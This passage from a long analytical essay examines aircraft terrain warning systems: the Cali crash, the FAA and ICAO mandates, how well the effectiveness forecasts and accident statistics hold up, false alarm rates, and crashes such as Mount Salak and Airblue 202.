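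The aircraft began a turn of about 90 degrees to the east, towards the mountains, and kept descending. The crew took about 45 seconds to notice and another 45 to correct the course. The controller at Cali had no radar. He asked for the aircraft's distance, and from the answer he should have known that it had passed a reporting point without the crew reporting it, but his English was apparently not good enough to question them in detail. The captain asked, "Where are we?" The first officer took over from the flight management computer and turned right, back towards the approach course, but by then a ridge stood between the aircraft and the valley.

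The GPWS called "Terrain, terrain" and then "Pull up". The crew immediately raised the nose and pushed the throttles fully forward, but the speedbrakes were still out and weakened the climb. Eleven seconds after the first alert, the aircraft hit the mountain at about 8,960 feet. According to the FAA, 159 people died. Four passengers survived.

The crew had full authority over the aircraft and used it without hesitation, but they learned of the danger too late, and the speedbrakes they had forgotten to retract weakened their climb. As an advisory system, GPWS could call for a climb but could not retract the speedbrakes.

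The accident also involved both kinds of automation that Wiener and Curry had put on separate axes. The flight management computer correctly carried out an instruction the captain had not meant to give, much as the autopilot on Flight 401 flew in a mode its pilots had not meant to select. The monitoring automation detected the result too late. A terrain display might have helped much earlier, during the minute and a half when the aircraft was leaving the valley, if someone had switched it on and looked at it.

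### The mandates

After Cali, the NTSB recommended that the FAA examine the enhanced system and, if it proved effective, require it on all transport-category aircraft. According to *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006), an FAA report to a joint government and industry safety team, this recommendation led to studies by the Volpe Center, which led to the rule.

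Other crashes besides Cali also contributed. In June 1994, a Learjet crashed south of Dulles, killing 12 people, and the NTSB asked for ordinary GPWS on business jets. The first Volpe study addressed that request, and the FAA extended it to turboprops. The Cali crash led to the inclusion of large airliners, which already had GPWS and had been thought well protected.

The FAA published its proposal in August 1998 and received more than 200 comments. About half came from people in parachuting, who pointed out that jump planes fly in good weather close to their home airfield, and the FAA exempted those planes. Business operators had less success. NBAA (2000) complained that the decision seemed to ignore "the excellent safety record of business aviation", but the FAA thought private and corporate operators had far too many terrain crashes.

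The final rule came out on 29 March 2000. It covered turbine-powered airplanes on the US register with six or more passenger seats, and airliners and scheduled cargo jets with any number of seats. Aircraft built after 29 March 2002 had to come with TAWS, and owners of older ones had until 29 March 2005 to install it.

The rule created two classes of equipment. Airliners and larger charter aircraft need Class A, which includes the old GPWS modes, a radio altimeter and a terrain display. Smaller aircraft may carry Class B, which warns of terrain ahead and of a premature descent but doesn't have to include the display or the radio altimeter. Without a radio altimeter, Class B lacks the independent check on the map that ALPA had wanted, but it was still a large addition for aircraft that had never carried any terrain warning.

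Some airlines installed TAWS before they were required to. The FAA expected about 1,100 of the roughly 6,000 affected airliners to have it by 2002 even without a rule. In 1998 the agency estimated that refitting an older jet would cost around $60,000.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flying, adopted a similar requirement. By 1 January 2007, every turbine-engined airplane weighing more than 5,700 kilograms at takeoff, or authorised to carry more than nine passengers, had to have a ground proximity warning system that looked ahead.

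### What the forecasts assumed

The FAA justified its rule partly by reporting that, in two Volpe studies, EGPWS could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the crashes examined. The two figures come from quite different studies, both finished before the rule and both titled *Investigation of Controlled Flight into Terrain*. Phillips's 1999 memorandum has the same main title, but it reconstructs 13 flight paths for engineers to test new designs against and does not estimate effectiveness.

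One of the two studies covered 44 crashes between 1985 and 1994. All involved turbine-powered aircraft with six to ten passenger seats, flying privately or for companies, and none had GPWS. According to the FAA's 1998 summary, the researchers calculated with computer models that ordinary GPWS could have avoided 33 of the crashes and EGPWS 42, which is the source of the 95 per cent figure. Trade groups noticed that the two systems differed by only nine crashes, and NBAA's own review of the period found just six that it thought relevant.

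The 100 per cent figure comes from a study of airline and commuter crashes. The researchers counted more than 100 fatal crashes into terrain worldwide between 1985 and 1995, but had the resources to analyse only nine in detail. They assumed that GPWS gives a warning of 12 to 15 seconds and found that EGPWS would have given a longer one in all nine cases, by more than 20 seconds in seven of them. In one case, the EGPWS warning was barely longer than the GPWS minimum, but the researchers argued that the display might have prevented the pilot's wrong turn. The 100 per cent therefore includes at least one case that depends on what the pilot would have noticed on the display.

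A replayed crash can show when an alarm would have sounded, because the flight path and the terrain are matters of record or reconstruction. It can't show what the crew would have done next. The pilots are dead or never heard that alarm, so the analyst has to supply their response, and the usual choice is a crew that believes the warning and climbs promptly. The chance of avoiding a crash is really a product of two chances:

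chance of avoiding the crash = chance that the alarm sounds in time × chance that the crew then responds correctly and in time

The Volpe percentages estimate how often alarms would sound in time, on the assumption that crews would almost always respond properly. If alarms sounded in time in 95 per cent of cases and crews responded properly in 80 per cent of those, the true figure would be 76 per cent.

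The airline study gives reason to doubt that crews always respond to warnings. The researchers judged that basic GPWS should have prevented four of the nine crashes. In two of those, the equipment was disconnected or faulty. In the other two, the warning sounded, but the crew coordinated poorly and did nothing decisive until it was too late. More time would probably have helped such crews, but they might still not have acted.

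The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association raised this point before the mandate, asking whether the crews' actions would have been "timely and accurate enough" once the alarm sounded. The FAA answered that these were terrain crashes by definition and that the alerts would have given the crews time to understand the danger and climb, which is the assumption the association had questioned. A business-aviation magazine (NBAA, 2026) still lists outdated or broken equipment and late or wrong responses to alerts as the biggest contributors to such crashes.

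A study that used pilots' estimates instead of a computer produced a much lower forecast. In *Estimating the Expected Effectiveness of Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, Mortimer and von Thaden (2000) identified 15 crashes into terrain among US commuter and charter flights from 1983 to 1998. They gave 26 experienced pilots short accounts of these crashes and asked them to estimate the probability that each crew would have avoided the accident with EGPWS. The median estimate was 59 per cent.

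This figure is an opinion based on brief narratives, and pilots who know that a flight crashed may be too pessimistic about its crew. The crashes also differed from those in the Volpe studies, so the gap between 59 and 95 per cent does not reliably measure how often pilots fail to respond. But the pilots were answering the more useful question, because they had to consider the crew as well as the alarm.

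The lower forecast would not have changed the decision for airliners. In 1998, the FAA used crash-prevention rates from the Volpe work to calculate that fitting TAWS to airliners would bring benefits worth about 6.5 times the cost. With only 59 per cent of those benefits, the ratio would still have been almost four to one.

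## How much of the fall in terrain crashes the warnings explain

Airliners fly into terrain far less often than they did before the warnings were introduced, but crashes from almost every other cause have also become rarer. Radar, navigation and training improved during the same decades and would have prevented some terrain crashes even without Bateman's device. The size of the fall also depends on which aircraft one counts.

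### The accident record

Most figures for the early years are counts of crashes, without the number of flights needed to calculate rates. Flight Safety Foundation's *An Analysis of Controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) Accidents of Commercial Operators 1988 through 1994* (1996) reports that US airlines had several terrain crashes a year in the early 1970s. Excluding the Soviet Union and China, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Human factors in accidents due to controlled flight into the ground* (1985) lists 32 fatal crashes of passenger aircraft into high ground between January 1976 and February 1982, with 1,676 people killed.

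The modern statistics cover different fleets. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers Western-built jets with more than 40 seats. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers commercial jets above about 27 tonnes, except those built in the former Soviet Union or China. IATA's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accident Analysis Report* (2018) also includes turboprops, down to 5,700 kilograms. None of the three covers business aviation, for which NBAA (2026) gives only a count from an accident database.

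| Aircraft | Period | Terrain crashes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger aircraft over 5,700 kg, world except the Soviet Union and China | January 1976 to February 1982 | 32 fatal, into high ground | Civil Aviation Authority |
| Commercial jets and turboprops, world | 2008 to 2012 | 34, or 0.20 per million flights | IATA |
| Commercial jets and turboprops, world | 2013 to 2017 | 13, or 0.07 per million flights | IATA |
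| Western-built jets, world | Ten years to 2005 | About 0.12 fatal per million flights | Airbus |
| Western-built jets, world | Ten years to 2025 | About 0.007 fatal per million flights | Airbus |
| Large commercial jets, world | 2016 to 2025 | 1 of 31 fatal accidents | Boeing |
| Business jets and turboprops | 2017 to 2025 | 38, with 114 deaths | NBAA |

The IATA rates in the table are averages of its yearly figures. The earlier Airbus rate is calculated from the latest rate and the 94 per cent fall that Airbus reports.

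The world's airlines improved late. The British count comes to about five crashes a year, and IATA's count for a period three decades later comes to just under five. Traffic roughly tripled in between, so the crash rate fell, but the number of crashes hardly changed. The comparison probably understates the improvement, because IATA also counts cargo flights and crashes on flat ground. IATA's yearly rate peaked at 0.29 per million flights in 2011 and had fallen to 0.02 by 2017.

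The latest rates rest on very few crashes. Airbus's figure for the ten years to 2025 represents about two, and one more would have reduced the fall from 94 per cent to 91 per cent. The jet statistics also miss some recent accidents. IATA (2026) mentions a terrain crash that killed 48 people in 2025, but neither Airbus nor Boeing counts it because the aircraft was a turboprop from the Commonwealth of Independent States. Other crashes may be missing from every count. According to IATA, African states completed only 19 per cent of the accident reports due for 2019 to 2023, and many accidents there go into a residual category, partly for lack of information.

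### What the published claims measure

People in aviation often say that large US airlines had almost no terrain crashes after 1974. This holds best for flights inside the United States. Two large US airliners, Eastern 980 and American 965, hit mountains in Bolivia and Colombia after the GPWS requirement took effect.

Young (2025), in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, reports that an earlier Airbus analysis found a sevenfold fall in the CFIT rate between 1997 and 2017, or about 86 per cent. The 94 per cent in the newest edition is a seventeenfold fall between 2005 and 2025. The two periods share twelve years, so multiplying the falls would count much of the improvement twice.

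NBAA reports the largest figure, a 98 per cent reduction in airline CFIT "incidents" over two decades. It gives no source or method, and "incidents" could include near misses. The difference between 94 and 98 per cent matters because a 94 per cent fall leaves three times as many crashes as a 98 per cent fall.

The sources also differ about the cause. NBAA says TAWS has "driven" the reduction. Young credits both ground proximity warnings and glass cockpits, which replace dials with electronic screens. Airbus credits glass cockpits, flight management systems and TAWS together, which is easier to defend because many aircraft have all three.

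### The clean record of 2006

In May 2006, Potter reported that no US-registered airplane with TAWS had ever had a CFIT accident, whether flying for an airline, a charter company or a private owner. The FAA's accident investigators said unofficially that they knew of no such accident anywhere in the world.

That record no longer holds. In August 2013 a UPS Airbus A300 with an enhanced system hit a hillside short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots.

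Even in 2006, how much the record proved depended on how many crashes the same aircraft would have had without TAWS. If crashes happen independently of one another, then:

chance of no crashes = e^(−number of crashes expected)

Large US airlines had so few terrain crashes by then that a year or two without one was weak evidence of the equipment's effect. Business aircraft are a better test. The Volpe study of them covered 44 terrain crashes in ten years. At that rate, there would have been about five crashes in the fourteen months between the TAWS deadline and Potter's report, and the chance of having none would have been below 1 per cent.

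But NBAA thought only six crashes from that decade were relevant. At that rate, fourteen months would bring 0.7 crashes on average, and there would be about an even chance of having none. Navigation had also improved since then, so some of the expected crashes might not have happened even without TAWS. The clean record is encouraging evidence for TAWS, but weaker evidence than Potter's word "perfect" suggests.

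### What else changed

The effect of the minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) is hard to separate from that of GPWS, because both were working in the United States by the late 1970s. In MSAW, a computer on the ground takes each aircraft's position and altitude from radar, projects its path forward and compares it with the terrain and obstacles below. If the aircraft is too low or soon will be, an alarm alerts the controller, who radios the crew. The controller who saw Flight 401 at 900 feet had only an altitude reading that he didn't quite trust, and an alarm might have prompted him to ask the crew a more direct question.

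Porter and Loomis credited MSAW with as many likely saves as GPWS. Like GPWS, MSAW leaves the flying to the pilots, so any reduction in crashes due to MSAW rather than GPWS still came from an advisory system. But MSAW depends on radar coverage, an attentive controller and a working radio link.

The crashes in Bolivia and Colombia suggest that such support from the ground mattered. US airliners flying abroad still had GPWS but not the help of US controllers, and Cali had no radar at all. If GPWS alone had made US airlines safe, they should have been about as safe abroad. But two crashes are far too few to measure the effect, and the terrain in the Andes is harder for GPWS to handle than most terrain in the United States.

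Approaches improved too. On older non-precision approaches, crews often descend in steps, levelling off at each minimum altitude, and they can go too low at any step. In a continuous descent final approach, they follow one steady slope instead. Lights beside the runway show whether the aircraft is above or below the correct slope, and more runways now have precision approaches or satellite-based ones with vertical guidance. Missing or broken navigation aids on the ground contributed to 49 per cent of the terrain crashes from 2008 to 2017 that IATA had enough information to classify.

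Turboprops had 33 of the 47 crashes in the ten years IATA covered, though its figures for 2025 imply that they make only about a tenth of flights. The ICAO rule of 2007 required look-ahead warnings on turboprops and jets above the same weight, so different rules can't explain much of the gap after that date. Some operators may have ignored the rule. Turboprops also serve many small airports with poor equipment, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

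Satellite navigation and map displays reduce the need for warnings, because a crew that can see its position on a map is less likely to stray towards a mountain. This makes them the strongest alternative to TAWS as an explanation for the fall in crashes. TAWS spread through the fleet during the same years and usually relies on GPS itself.

Training changed as well. Crew resource management, which teaches pilots to share information and challenge one another's mistakes, became standard in the 1980s. In 1992 the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit safety organisation, set up a task force of more than 150 representatives from across the industry to halve CFIT accidents in five years. According to Young, it produced a risk checklist in six languages and a training package that included escape manoeuvres for particular aircraft. Some of this training makes terrain warnings more effective, because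 a crew that has practised the escape is more likely to fly it well. Part of the fall in accidents is therefore due to training and warnings together, and accident counts can't show how much each contributed to that part.

### Aircraft with and without warnings

The most quoted comparison of aircraft with and without GPWS is a study by Khatwa and Roelen of the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, published by the Flight Safety Foundation in 1996. They collected data on 156 fatal CFIT accidents involving commercial operators from 1988 to 1994. Among the aircraft whose equipment was known, 75 per cent had no GPWS.

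This sounds like strong evidence for GPWS, but it means little without the share of all flights that carried the system. If 75 per cent of flights also lacked GPWS, then aircraft with and without it crashed equally often. The comparison that matters is:

relative risk = (crashes with GPWS ÷ flights with GPWS) ÷ (crashes without GPWS ÷ flights without GPWS)

The 75 per cent figure fits very different answers:

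| Share of flights with GPWS | Crash rate with GPWS, compared with the rate without |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Three times as high |
| 25 per cent | The same |
| 50 per cent | One third |
| 75 per cent | One ninth |
| 90 per cent | One twenty-seventh |

Khatwa and Roelen knew about the problem. They had meant to estimate the risk associated with each factor, but couldn't get most of the data they needed on flights that didn't crash.

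Even with those data, the comparison would not have been fair. Khatwa and Roelen's sample ranged from major airlines to air taxis, many of which flew aircraft too small for the GPWS rules of the time. Air taxi operators without GPWS often also lack an airline's training and dispatchers, and they may fly to airports without radar. North America supplied 34.6 per cent of the sample, probably because US accident records were easier to obtain. Among major airlines' scheduled services, Khatwa and Roelen found the lowest CFIT rates in North America and the Middle East. GPWS could explain North America's low rate, but radar and MSAW could explain it equally well.

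The British study narrows the comparison to aircraft that should have had GPWS. ICAO's first standard covered only larger aircraft newly certificated from July 1979 and recommended the system for older ones, so countries adopted it at different speeds. The Civil Aviation Authority saw signs that terrain crashes had become less common in the United States, which followed both the standard and the recommendation, but not worldwide. It suggested that uneven adoption might explain the difference.

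The Authority then examined 17 crashes into high ground between 1976 and 1981, all involving turbine aircraft covered by the standard or the recommendation. Nine of the aircraft had no GPWS. On two more, the airlines had disabled it to match unequipped aircraft in the same fleet. Four had a working system, and the investigators could not tell whether the remaining two did. For nine of the eleven aircraft known to lack a working system, the Authority judged that GPWS would probably have given a warning in time for a crew that responded promptly and correctly.

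Nine out of eleven is 82 per cent, which is best read as an upper limit for that generation of equipment because, like the Volpe forecasts, it assumes the crew responds well. Differences between airlines affect this estimate less than they affect a comparison of crash counts for equipped and unequipped aircraft, because the analysts examined each flight path and judged what a warning would have added.

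Airbus compares aircraft by generation. Its second generation includes the Boeing 727 and the L-1011, and its third, which dates from 1980, includes the 757 and most later 737s. The third generation's fatal CFIT rate is 87 per cent lower than the second's. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of warnings, because many second-generation jets had GPWS, and third-generation jets, including the 757 that crashed at Cali, flew for well over a decade before TAWS existed. The reduction reflects the combined effect of screens, navigation and warnings, along with any differences in who flew the aircraft and where.

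Recorded recoveries at least show that the warnings themselves can prevent crashes. When a crew in cloud climbs only after an alarm, the recovery can be credited to the warning rather than to other improvements, such as better approach charts. The NASA reports include a few likely saves of this kind. IATA reviewed 51 accidents and incidents from 2008 to 2017 whose reports mention a terrain warning system, and judged that crews responded properly in about 39 per cent. This figure is not a success rate for the equipment, because it omits unreported recoveries and a proper response may still come too late.

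### A range for the effect

Comparing terrain crashes with loss of control in flight, such as a stall, roughly accounts for the general improvement in flying, because terrain warnings do nothing to prevent loss of control. In Airbus's figures, the fatal accident rate for loss of control fell by 72 per cent over the same twenty years in which the CFIT rate fell by 94 per cent.

Suppose that general improvements would have cut terrain crashes by 72 per cent too. For every 100 crashes at the start, 28 would then remain at the end. There were actually six, 79 per cent fewer than 28. That further fall is an estimate of the combined effect of measures aimed specifically at terrain, including TAWS, navigation and better approaches. It may be too low, because newer jets have flight controls designed to prevent loss of control, so not all of the 72 per cent came from general improvements.

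The spread of equipment gives a second estimate. According to Airbus, the share of flights with both a flight management system and TAWS technology grew from 68 to 99 per cent over the twenty years. If an aircraft with this equipment has 13 per cent of the risk of one without, as the gap between generations might suggest, the average risk across the fleet changes as follows:

- At the start: 0.32 + (0.68 × 0.13) = 0.41
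- At the end: 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.13) = 0.14

That is a fall of 66 per cent from the spread of the equipment alone.

Both estimates still include the effect of navigation. If TAWS caused the whole fall, it cut the rate by 66 to 79 per cent. If TAWS and the other measures each cut the rate by the same proportion, TAWS cut it by 42 to 54 per cent. The equal split is only an assumption, and the true share could be smaller. A reasonable range for the cut due to TAWS is therefore about 40 to 80 per cent, on top of whatever GPWS had already achieved. That range implies that without the spread of TAWS, Western-built jets would now fly into terrain between 1.7 and 5 times as often.

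The upper half of that range seems more likely. Third-generation jets already had flight management systems and navigation displays in the 1980s and 1990s, and crews still flew some of them into mountains. The main additions since then have been satellite navigation and TAWS. There is no comparable estimate for business aviation, because NBAA reports 38 crashes but not the number of flights or how many aircraft carried a working system.

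## Warnings that were ignored, mistaken or missing

The forecasts supporting the mandates mostly assumed that crews would climb when warned. Crews have since made millions of flights with the equipment, which records how they respond to its warnings.

### How crews respond

Honeywell's computer stores data from 20 seconds before each alert to 10 seconds after it. Yasuo Ishihara of Honeywell analysed the records from 18 million flights, and *À la Mode* (Darby, 2012), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, described the results. Ishihara counted a pilot as responding once the nose had risen by more than 1.4 degrees. The most common delay was two seconds, whether the alert concerned sink rate, rising terrain, low clearance or wind shear. Pilots responded as quickly to cautions as to warnings, although Ishihara had expected them to react much sooner to "Terrain, pull up".

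He had also expected crews to respond to "pull up" warnings more often than to other alerts, but they didn't. Wind shear alerts had the highest response rate, followed by "Too low, gear". Perhaps crews find the gear alert easy to believe because they can check it at a glance.

Two seconds is well within the 12 to 15 seconds that the FAA allowed for pilot and aircraft to react. But the figure covers only pilots who began to respond within ten seconds, because the recording then stops. A crew that climbed after fifteen seconds looks the same in these records as one that never climbed. The measure is also imprecise, because pilots also raise the nose when they start to level off for landing. That could matter for the sink rate alerts, 67 per cent of which came below 200 feet.

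The records don't include the date, time of day or weather. Ishihara pointed out that many alerts might have come in clear daylight, when procedures don't always require a climb, so some pilots may have been right not to respond. This is also the manufacturer's analysis of its own product.

Richard Meikle, who leads an NBAA working group on terrain crashes, has seen industry data on how crews respond to warnings. He calls response rates "generally quite poor" and says they don't seem to depend on whether crews are in cloud or clear air, by night or day, over mountains or flat land. He gives no figures, but if he is right, good visibility can't excuse most of the missing responses.

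NBAA began a survey in March 2026 to find out why pilots don't respond to warnings in time. Meikle suspects that some crews think they have more time than they do, and that others doubt the warning. He says pilots generally learn how the system connects to the rest of the aircraft, but not necessarily the logic that triggers an alert. The survey was still running when Business Aviation Insider's *NBAA Safety Committee Works to Reduce Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accidents* appeared in the May/June 2026 issue. NBAA plans to use the results to advise manufacturers. Pilots choose whether to answer and explain their own behaviour after the fact, so NBAA will probably learn more about what they think of the alarms than about how often they obey them.

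### How often the alarm is right

Pilots have some reason to doubt the warnings. The table groups the causes of the look-ahead and clearance floor alerts in Honeywell's records, as IATA published them.

| Cause | Share of alerts | Kind of alert |
|---|---|---|
| Runway or terrain data missing, wrong or too coarse | 59 per cent | False |
| Wrong position or altitude fed to the computer | 26 per cent | False |
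| Manoeuvring close to terrain in visual flight | 12 per cent | Nuisance |
| Premature descent, or flight towards terrain or an obstacle | 2 per cent | Genuine |
| Other | 1 per cent | Unknown |

Missing runways account for 44 percentage points of the first row, which is consistent with IATA's description of the figure as nearly half. The other shares depend on the assumption that the slices of IATA's chart follow the order of its labels, so the 2 per cent for real danger is less certain.

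The older modes also had problems. Fifty-seven per cent of low-clearance alerts were false, mostly because of faulty radio altimeters. Darby also describes some newer Boeing 737s that calculated their own glideslope incorrectly at certain airports, including Kos in Greece and Madeira in Portugal. Their crews got many "Glideslope" alerts while flying the correct path.

FlightGlobal reports a finding by the UK Civil Aviation Authority that false alarms were seven times as common as genuine warnings. On that figure:

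chance that an alert is genuine = 1 ÷ (1 + 7) = 1 in 8

The figure in the Honeywell chart is closer to 1 in 50. The two figures come from different sets of flights and may define a genuine alert differently. By either figure, a pilot who assumes an alert is unwanted will usually be right.

The Authority worried that so many false alarms would slow crews down when a real one came. But it found only about 26 alerts per million flights, or one in every 38,000. A short-haul pilot making 500 flights a year for thirty years makes 15,000 flights, so at that rate most pilots would retire without hearing an alert. Honeywell's analysis of flights in 2005 gave a higher rate of up to 60 per million, or just under one per career.

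So the average pilot can't have learned distrust from long personal experience. But the alerts are not spread evenly, and a pilot who flies regularly to an airport like Kos may hear the same unwanted alert repeatedly. NBAA mentions another such airport, Henderson Executive Airport near Las Vegas, where pilots reported terrain alerts on a long visual approach. Crews also talk to one another, so pilots can come to distrust an alarm they have never heard.

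Bateman told FlightGlobal that database errors typically caused about two-thirds of the unwanted warnings, and that free updates would fix most of those errors. If operators installed the updates and they worked as he expected, the number of false alerts for each genuine one would fall from seven to a little over two, and the chance that an alert was genuine would rise from 1 in 8 to about 3 in 10.

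### Why a crew should usually climb anyway

An alarm that is wrong seven times out of eight can still be worth obeying. Climbing is the better choice when:

chance alert is genuine × harm of a crash > chance it is false × harm of a needless climb

If the chance of a crash without climbing is 1 in 8, the crew should climb when a crash is more than seven times as bad as a needless climb. At 1 in 50, the threshold is 49 times as bad. A needless climb uses some fuel, takes a few minutes and frightens the passengers. A crash into a mountain usually kills everyone, which is far more than 49 times as bad, so the crew should climb in both cases.

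This is a little too simple, because some crews would notice the ground in time without the alarm, and a sudden climb carries its own risks. Suppose one genuine alert in ten would end in a crash if ignored, and one emergency climb in 10,000 causes a crash, perhaps by taking the aircraft into other traffic. Among 800 alerts, 100 would be genuine. A fleet that ignored all 800 would have ten crashes, while one that always climbed would have 0.08, provided the climbs worked. These two rates are invented, but together they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred for ignoring the alerts to be safer.

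A pilot can improve on the 1 in 8 estimate with evidence that would look different if the alert were genuine, such as the view ahead in clear daylight. In cloud, a crew's confidence that there is no high ground nearby is very weak evidence. Crews about to fly into a mountain usually have the same confidence, because without it they would already have turned away.

### Mount Salak, 2012

On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet took off from Jakarta on a demonstration flight for potential customers. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (NTSC) describes how the captain came to switch off a correct warning.

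The crew asked to descend from 10,000 feet to 6,000, and the controller agreed. The minimum safe altitude was 6,900 feet near the airport and 13,200 feet farther out, and the cockpit charts showed no terrain for the area. While the aircraft circled over low ground, the captain showed a guest the terrain display and said there was "no problem with terrain, at this moment". The guest agreed that the ground was flat, and they began discussing fuel consumption.

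The autopilot was turning the aircraft towards a heading that the captain had selected earlier. When the aircraft reached that heading, it stopped turning and flew out of the circle towards Mount Salak. As on Flight 401, the autopilot did what a pilot had set it to do while the crew was attending to something else.

| Seconds after the first warning | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | "Terrain ahead, pull up" |
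| 2 to 8 | "Avoid terrain", six times; the co-pilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 10 | The captain switches off the look-ahead function and says, "may be ... data base" |
| 24 | Last moment at which the crew could still have escaped, according to simulator tests |
| 31 | A separate system calls "Gear not down" |
| 38 | Impact at about 6,000 feet |

All 45 people on board died. When the captain pressed the button, 14 of the 24 seconds were left. Twenty-four seconds may be too high an estimate, because the test pilots who flew the simulations, from Sukhoi and a Russian research institute, knew what was coming.

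The captain's guess about the database was quite good. On Honeywell's figures, database problems cause more terrain alerts than anything else, though the Superjet carried another maker's system. He also knew the equipment far better than most pilots, having supervised its certification tests on the Superjet and taken part in nine of the test flights, nearly 24 hours in all. But he had no evidence that this alert was false, and the co-pilot had said a few minutes earlier that they could see the ground only sometimes, through gaps in the cloud. The captain may have judged the odds correctly and still made the wrong decision, because climbing and turning would have been only a minor inconvenience.

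The manual partly supported him. It required immediate action on a red warning, but it also said that pilots who doubted the alerts' reliability "may inhibit" the look-ahead function and contact the manufacturer. The passage that the NTSC quotes doesn't limit this permission to clear weather or to times when no warning is sounding. On this system, a warning displays the terrain on both pilots' screens, and switching off the function removes that display as well as the voice.

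The five basic modes stayed on, but the transcript includes no warning from them. The aircraft hit a slope of about 85 degrees, which a downward-pointing radio altimeter could hardly detect in time. Jakarta's radar could also have alerted the controller, but nobody had entered the terrain around Mount Salak into it. The controller was handling about 14 aircraft without an assistant or a supervisor.

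### Airblue 202, 2010

Two years earlier, the crew of Airblue Flight 202 had a similar amount of warning and left the system on. The Airbus A321 from Karachi was circling to land at Islamabad, Pakistan, on 28 July 2010 when it flew into the Margalla Hills. All 152 people on board died, according to Code7700's *case study air blue 202*, which reproduces the official narrative.

The first "Terrain ahead, pull up" came 40 seconds before impact, according to *A321, vicinity Islamabad Pakistan, 2010*, an account based on the official report. The look-ahead warnings continued until seven seconds before the crash, and two more warnings from the older modes followed. The altitude varied a little, but the crew made no clear attempt to escape. Forty seconds is twice the minimum the FAA had asked manufacturers to provide, so the crew had enough time.

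According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the official finding was that the crew broke the procedures for a visual approach and ignored several calls from controllers and 21 terrain warnings. The captain seems to have dismissed warnings from people as he did the automated ones. Dawn reports that he disregarded the controller's suggestions several times and told the first officer, "let him say whatever he wants to say." He had also been lecturing the first officer during the flight, which can't have made it easier for the younger man to challenge him.

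The controllers had asked whether the crew could see the ground, and were reassured when the crew said yes. The captain may have been reassured too, since a pilot who can see the ground has more right to judge an alert for himself. But seeing the ground below doesn't mean the path ahead is clear.

Saying that a crew "ignored" a warning is also a guess about what the pilots were thinking. A confused crew can hear an alarm, believe it and still not know which way to turn. The Express Tribune reports that ICAO experts later reinvestigated the Airblue 202 crash, called the published report incomplete and concluded that the pilot had lost control of the aircraft. If that is correct, the crash is a weaker example of a crew refusing a warning than the official finding suggests.

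### Paris, 2022

*Serious incident to the AIRBUS A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, describes an approach to Paris-Charles de Gaulle on 23 May 2022 in which the crew received no warning. The aircraft was flying from Stockholm with 172 passengers. The instrument landing system was out of service for work, so the crew used a satellite approach in which the aircraft takes its vertical guidance from the pressure altimeter.

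A controller gave the crew an altimeter setting of 1011 hectopascals instead of the correct 1001. Both pilots entered the wrong number, so their instruments showed matching altitudes. The aircraft flew a steady approach about 280 feet below the correct path, in a rain shower and with no view of the ground. The approach lights were also off (BEA, *Final report summary*, 2024).

The crew began to climb away when the altimeter showed the minimum height for continuing without seeing the runway, which they could not see. The aircraft came within 6 feet of the ground nearly a mile short of the runway, and neither pilot knew. The airline told its crews to add 50 feet to the published minimum on such approaches. Without that addition, the aircraft would presumably have hit the ground before it began to climb.

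The terrain warning system gave no warning, and Honeywell's examination found that it was working as designed. None of the five basic modes applied, because the aircraft was descending at a normal rate with its gear and flaps set for landing, and the glideslope mode doesn't work on this type of approach. That left the terrain clearance floor, which has to stop some distance short of the runway, or every landing would set it off. How far short depends on the software and on how accurate the computer's position estimate is.

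This aircraft had software from 1998, and its terrain computer took its position from the flight management system rather than directly from GPS. Honeywell estimated that with this setup the floor ended 1.9 nautical miles from the runway. By the time the aircraft was dangerously low, it was closer than that and had no protection. An alert would have sounded only if the altimeter setting had been wrong by 23 hectopascals, more than twice the actual error.

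Honeywell had brought the floor closer to the runway in a version released in 2003. With that version and GPS, the crew would have heard "Too low, terrain" at 200 feet above the ground, 15 seconds before the aircraft reached its lowest point. FlightGlobal reports that a Mexicana Airbus A319 without the upgrade had earlier clipped power lines 0.6 nautical miles from the runway at Zacatecas, Mexico, and that its crew got no alert either.

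Airbus and Honeywell sent airlines letters between 2004 and 2010 encouraging them to upgrade, but upgrading wasn't mandatory. Airbus estimated that about 600 of its aircraft still in service could have the older software, which European rules don't require airlines to replace. Even the current minimum standard for new equipment doesn't require an alert in the conditions of the Paris approach, although Honeywell's later versions exceed it and would have given one.

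The control tower did get an alarm from the minimum safe altitude warning. It came late, the controller took several seconds to pass it on and used the wrong words, and the crew didn't hear the message. The BEA then looked at 89 cases from 2019 to 2022 in which aircraft under French control had flown too low, and found that some controllers reacted slowly to the alarm or not at all. According to the French air navigation service, controllers consider many of these alarms untimely or don't understand them.

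The crew flew the second approach with the same wrong setting. This time they saw the ground from more than 600 feet, corrected the path and landed. They had the skill and authority to avoid the danger on both approaches, but on the first they did not know about it.

### When the position is false

A GPS feed would have helped in Paris, but it also gives the terrain computer another source of error. People can jam GPS by drowning out the satellite signals, or spoof it by replacing them with counterfeit signals that give a false position.

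GPS jamming may leave the computer with a less exact position from another source, similar to the one the Paris aircraft was using. Spoofing is potentially worse, because the computer may compare the aircraft's path with terrain in the wrong place. It could then issue a "pull up" warning over the sea or fail to warn of a mountain ahead. GPS faults apparently caused about 3 per cent of the alerts in Honeywell's records, but those records end in 2012 and are a poor guide to how often such alerts occur where someone is deliberately interfering with GPS.

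By October 2025, IATA's advice on terrain crashes covered GPS interference. Yeates (2025), in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain*, told airlines to use GPS as the position source, keep the warning equipment active at all times, and report interference promptly. Following the first two recommendations together can cause problems for a crew whose GPS position is false, since the equipment may then keep producing alarms that the crew knows are wrong.

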